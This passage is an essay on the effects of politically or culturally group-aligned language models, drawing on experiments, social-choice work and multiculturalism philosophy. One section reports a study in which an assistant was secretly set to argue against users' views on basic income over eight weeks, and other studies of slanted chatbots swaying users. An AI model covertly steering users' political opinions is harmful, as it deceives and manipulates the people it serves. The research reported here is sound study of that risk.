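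*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested politically slanted versions of GPT-3.5, now long outdated, on 299 Democrats and Republicans. Models with opposing politics readily swayed participants. After talking to a liberal model, Republicans playing the part of a mayor cut public safety's share of the spare budget by 6.6 percentage points. Models that shared participants' politics had a narrower effect, increasing opposition to a little-known policy associated with the other party but not support for one associated with their own.

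Talking with a model that agrees with them also affects how people feel about political opponents. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points at the start. Relative to a comparison group whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, the gap fell by 3.1 points when the chatbot shared their party but disagreed, and by 5.3 points when it belonged to the other party but agreed. Both effects on warmth had disappeared a month later. Participants found the conversations that broke with expectations less satisfying, so a developer who selects models by satisfaction will tend to discard the ones that narrow the gap.

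The same mechanism can work through what people post. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ChatGPT-assisted replies reinforced the prevailing position when people answered their own side and slightly moderated it when they answered the other side. The reinforcement was stronger. ChatGPT is a general model, so keeping one model for everyone would not remove this problem.

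### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do on their own. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

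Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

One reason was that the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than people who had fewer.

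Few conversations with general models raise contested questions, and the same should be true of group models. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. A group model that differs from the general one only on contested questions would therefore rarely give its user a different answer.

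However, the assistant behind the 1-point result argued against its users, so the result does not show that agreement is harmless. Users rated the assistant slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it. A company that covertly opposes its users therefore risks losing them, whereas people tend to like a model that agrees with them and think it unbiased. The assistant also had to wait for a chance to slip in a remark, while a group model can give a user who asks about car-free streets a full answer from the group's perspective.

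Small shifts could also go unnoticed. If agreement moved each of two equal groups 1 point towards its own side, the gap between them would grow by 2 points, but the overall average opinion would not change.

The 21-point result suggests a different harm. One conversation that presented a good opposing argument changed many people's minds, and a user whose model always agrees with them may never have that conversation. Group models could thus keep a public divided without making anyone more extreme. This risk is plausible, but its size is unknown because no experiment has yet given people group-aligned models for months and then measured their beliefs.

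### One model for everyone

Defenders of group models answer that a single model also narrows public debate, because millions of people get similar answers from a few similar systems, absorb them and pass them on. Researchers call reliance on the same systems "algorithmic monoculture". The 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' survey, which matched only 41% of people's preferences, are an example of systems that give similar answers.

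*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this narrowing leads towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthier populations, whose writing dominates the training data, rather than towards a neutral centre. If so, a shared model gives the public common ground by moving other groups towards those norms.

Researchers disagree about how far models have converged. Jiang and colleagues (2025), who described an "Artificial Hivemind", reported that metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 750 responses from 15 newer models. Of these responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the other images were too varied to form a second cluster.

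Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the 2025 paper measured similarity. The paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt still passed the paper's threshold for convergence. The paper also had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show that people would be more original. Changing only the prompt made the models' answers more varied.

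The harm from convergence is also uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of hiring markets in which participants follow advice, concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. But overall welfare indicates little about who loses, and it could stay high even if every employer's software rejected the same applicants.

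Separate models would not necessarily restore the lost variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers and an assistant that adapt to each other, and finds that personalisation preserves differences between writers only under certain conditions. Group models have the further problem that most variety lies within groups. If two models each give their group's majority answer, society as a whole still gets both answers, but each resident gets only one.

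The monoculture argument is therefore a good reason to want models that offer a range of views, but a weaker reason to want one model per group. A single model that sets out several reasonable answers about the streets would expose each resident to more views, while leaving them all with the same facts to argue about.

### Members who disagree with their group

A group's model can burden the group's dissenters in much the same way that a pooled model burdens the group. Political philosophers have debated this problem, which they call "minorities within minorities", since the 1990s.

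Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguished two kinds of claims a cultural group might make. External protections shield the group from decisions by the larger society, for instance by guaranteeing it land or a public language. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members in the name of tradition. He argued that liberals should support external protections where they make groups more equal, and reject internal restrictions.

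Susan Moller Okin replied in the essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) that this test misses much of what happens to women. A group may have no formal rule against educating girls while its families quietly favour sons. A group's spokespeople are also often its older men, so Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights. Critics such as the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged minority women's lives from the standpoint of the dominant culture.

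Suppose a religious community commissions a model, and 60% of its labellers think a young woman should put marriage before a university place in another city. If the developer trains on the most common answer, the model will recommend marriage almost every time. The model is an external protection when members can use it instead of a secular pooled model whose answers would dismiss their faith. It becomes an internal restriction if community leaders require members to use it. Okin's objection applies even if use is voluntary, because a 19-year-old who asks for advice at home will get an answer that suggests her whole community agrees, although 40% of the labellers did not.

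Such dissent is common. Zhang and colleagues sorted people in five countries by whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and by whether they preferred answers that stressed security or self-expression. All four combinations had substantial support in every country, so a national model built on average preferences would be a poor match for many citizens.

Defenders of group authority usually say that members can leave. Chandran Kukathas argued that a liberal state should largely let groups run their own affairs as long as members are free to go. Okin answered in 2002 that leaving is often unrealistic for women with little education or money of their own, who may lose their family and community if they go. Many also want to stay and have the group treat them better.

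Leaving a model is far easier than leaving a religion. The 19-year-old can open another assistant and ask again without harming her family life, so the option to leave is a stronger defence here than in the original debate. It still only works if she knows the model reflects a majority's views, another model is available, and nobody else controls her account.

Habit may also keep people from switching models. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues describe, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, although some no doubt still liked it. Being able to switch also protects dissenters only as users. The young woman can change her own model but not her father's, just as the employee can't change the partisan assistant that the manager uses.

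When dissenters stop using the group's model, it can also get worse for the members who stay. If half of the 40% who disagree leave and no longer label for it, the majority's share of the judgements rises from 60% to 75%. A group that wants to keep its dissenters should therefore train on the whole spread of members' answers, or have the model mention that members disagree.

### Shared limits on what a group may ask for

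Some groups want things they should not be given. If most members of a group enjoy contempt for another group, a model trained on their preferences will learn that contempt. Gabriel notes that people sometimes want to see others harmed, and that even well-informed, consistent preferences can be malicious. Similarly, Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that strong majority support for a discriminatory policy does not make the policy just.

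People's preferences can also work against their own interests. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities often learn to expect little. Members of the disability organisation who have put up with broken lifts for years might approve of replies that advise patience, and a model trained on those choices would pass on their low expectations.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose to let preferences vary inside fixed limits. Their framework has three tiers:

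| Tier | Who decides | Possible rule for a question about the streets |
|---|---|---|
| One | National or supranational authorities, whose restrictions nobody below can lift | No incitement to violence against drivers or cyclists |
| Two | The company that provides the model, which may add restrictions or requirements | The same traffic and access figures for everyone |
| Three | The user, within the limits above | Recommendations that put step-free access first |

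The examples in the last column are illustrative. Kirk and colleagues wrote about models that adapt to individuals, so a group's rules would need a separate level, probably between the company's and the user's. If the user's choices come last and the group can't override them, a member who disagrees with the group can still ask for arguments in favour of closing the streets.

Limits answer the objection about harmful preferences only if somebody sets them well. Governments can ban real abuses but also criticism of themselves, and Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. Companies have an incentive to set limits that please their customers. A majority vote would let the larger groups decide which of a small group's beliefs count as harmful, when the small group wanted its own model to escape the majority's judgement.

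Training on pooled feedback also requires a choice about whose preferences define the common target. Törnberg and colleagues observe that the dispute moves to this choice, which they would not leave to market share or to whichever users send the most feedback. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) holds that shared principles are legitimate only if the people they affect already have a recognised right to speak about them.

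Existing statements of principle fall short of that. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented. The shared terms also hid disagreement, since two groups can both endorse fairness when one means equal procedures and the other means equal results.

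Narrow limits are easier to defend because people who disagree about car-free streets, marriage and God can mostly agree that a model should not threaten anyone, invent facts or help deny someone a job because of their religion. As more limits are added, they increasingly apply one group's morality to all the others.

### Self-determination and principles for everyone

One of the two main arguments for group models is self-determination: people are entitled to run affairs that are mainly their own, so a group may decide how a model advises its members about its faith, customs or needs. Kirk and colleagues list autonomy, participation and better service for marginalised communities, including people with disabilities, among the benefits of adapting models to their users.

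The other argument is about fair treatment. Kymlicka pointed out that a state can't be neutral between cultures, since it has to choose official languages and public holidays, and these choices usually favour the majority. Special rights for minorities can correct that advantage. Default models aren't neutral either. Kirk and colleagues call ordinary training a form of "implicit personalisation" to the labellers. They cite one OpenAI project in which five contractors supplied half of the data, and an Anthropic project in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. Seen this way, training a model for people with limited mobility fits it to their preferences, as ordinary training already does for a few contractors.

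The argument from self-determination applies only if the group can make decisions, so it supports a model built by the disability organisation much better than a "Republican model" that a developer builds from survey data. The argument from fair treatment applies only if the group gets a better result, which a single model that takes the group into account might also provide. The people a model serves badly also do the work of correcting it, which Kirk and colleagues warn can become unpaid labour for the company's benefit.

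Gabriel starts from the same disagreement but asks which principles people with different values could all accept for AI. He doesn't ask which morality is true, because reasonable people would still differ about it, and building one answer into a powerful technology would let some people dominate the rest. He considers three ways to find principles that everyone could accept.

The first is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer grounds for them. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they would rule out a threatening reply without settling what to recommend about the streets.

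Rawls also proposed the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and under human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. With group models, people would choose without knowing whether they will be the manager or the employee, the believer or the dissenting daughter. They would have reason to allow group models for advice on members' own lives but not for decisions about other people, and to insist that anyone can switch models.

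The remaining route is to combine people's views by a formula or a vote. Gabriel sees serious obstacles to using a formula, because individual preferences are often inconsistent and, by a proven result in social choice theory, every rule for combining them violates some modest requirement for being reasonable. People could instead settle the general principles by discussion and voting, and leave the details open.

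Self-determination is compatible with Gabriel's approach as long as common principles set the limits and each group decides within them. The two conflict when a group rejects one of the principles, for example by denying that women should have an equal say. Gabriel argues that wide support within a society does not excuse oppression, and the same reasoning applies to a group within that society. He adds that even decent groups come into conflict because their ideas of right and wrong differ, so giving each group's model its own morality would leave disputes between groups unresolved.

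Neuman surveys critics of impartial principles. The economist John Harsanyi showed that people choosing behind a veil of ignorance could reasonably maximise average welfare, which gives the worst-off no priority. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that a supposedly impartial standpoint is often that of the dominant group. People who have never had to plan a journey around kerbs and broken lifts may not think to protect those who do, even if they sincerely try to set aside who they are. A panel that sets limits for the city's models would therefore need members with limited mobility, including some who want the streets closed to cars.
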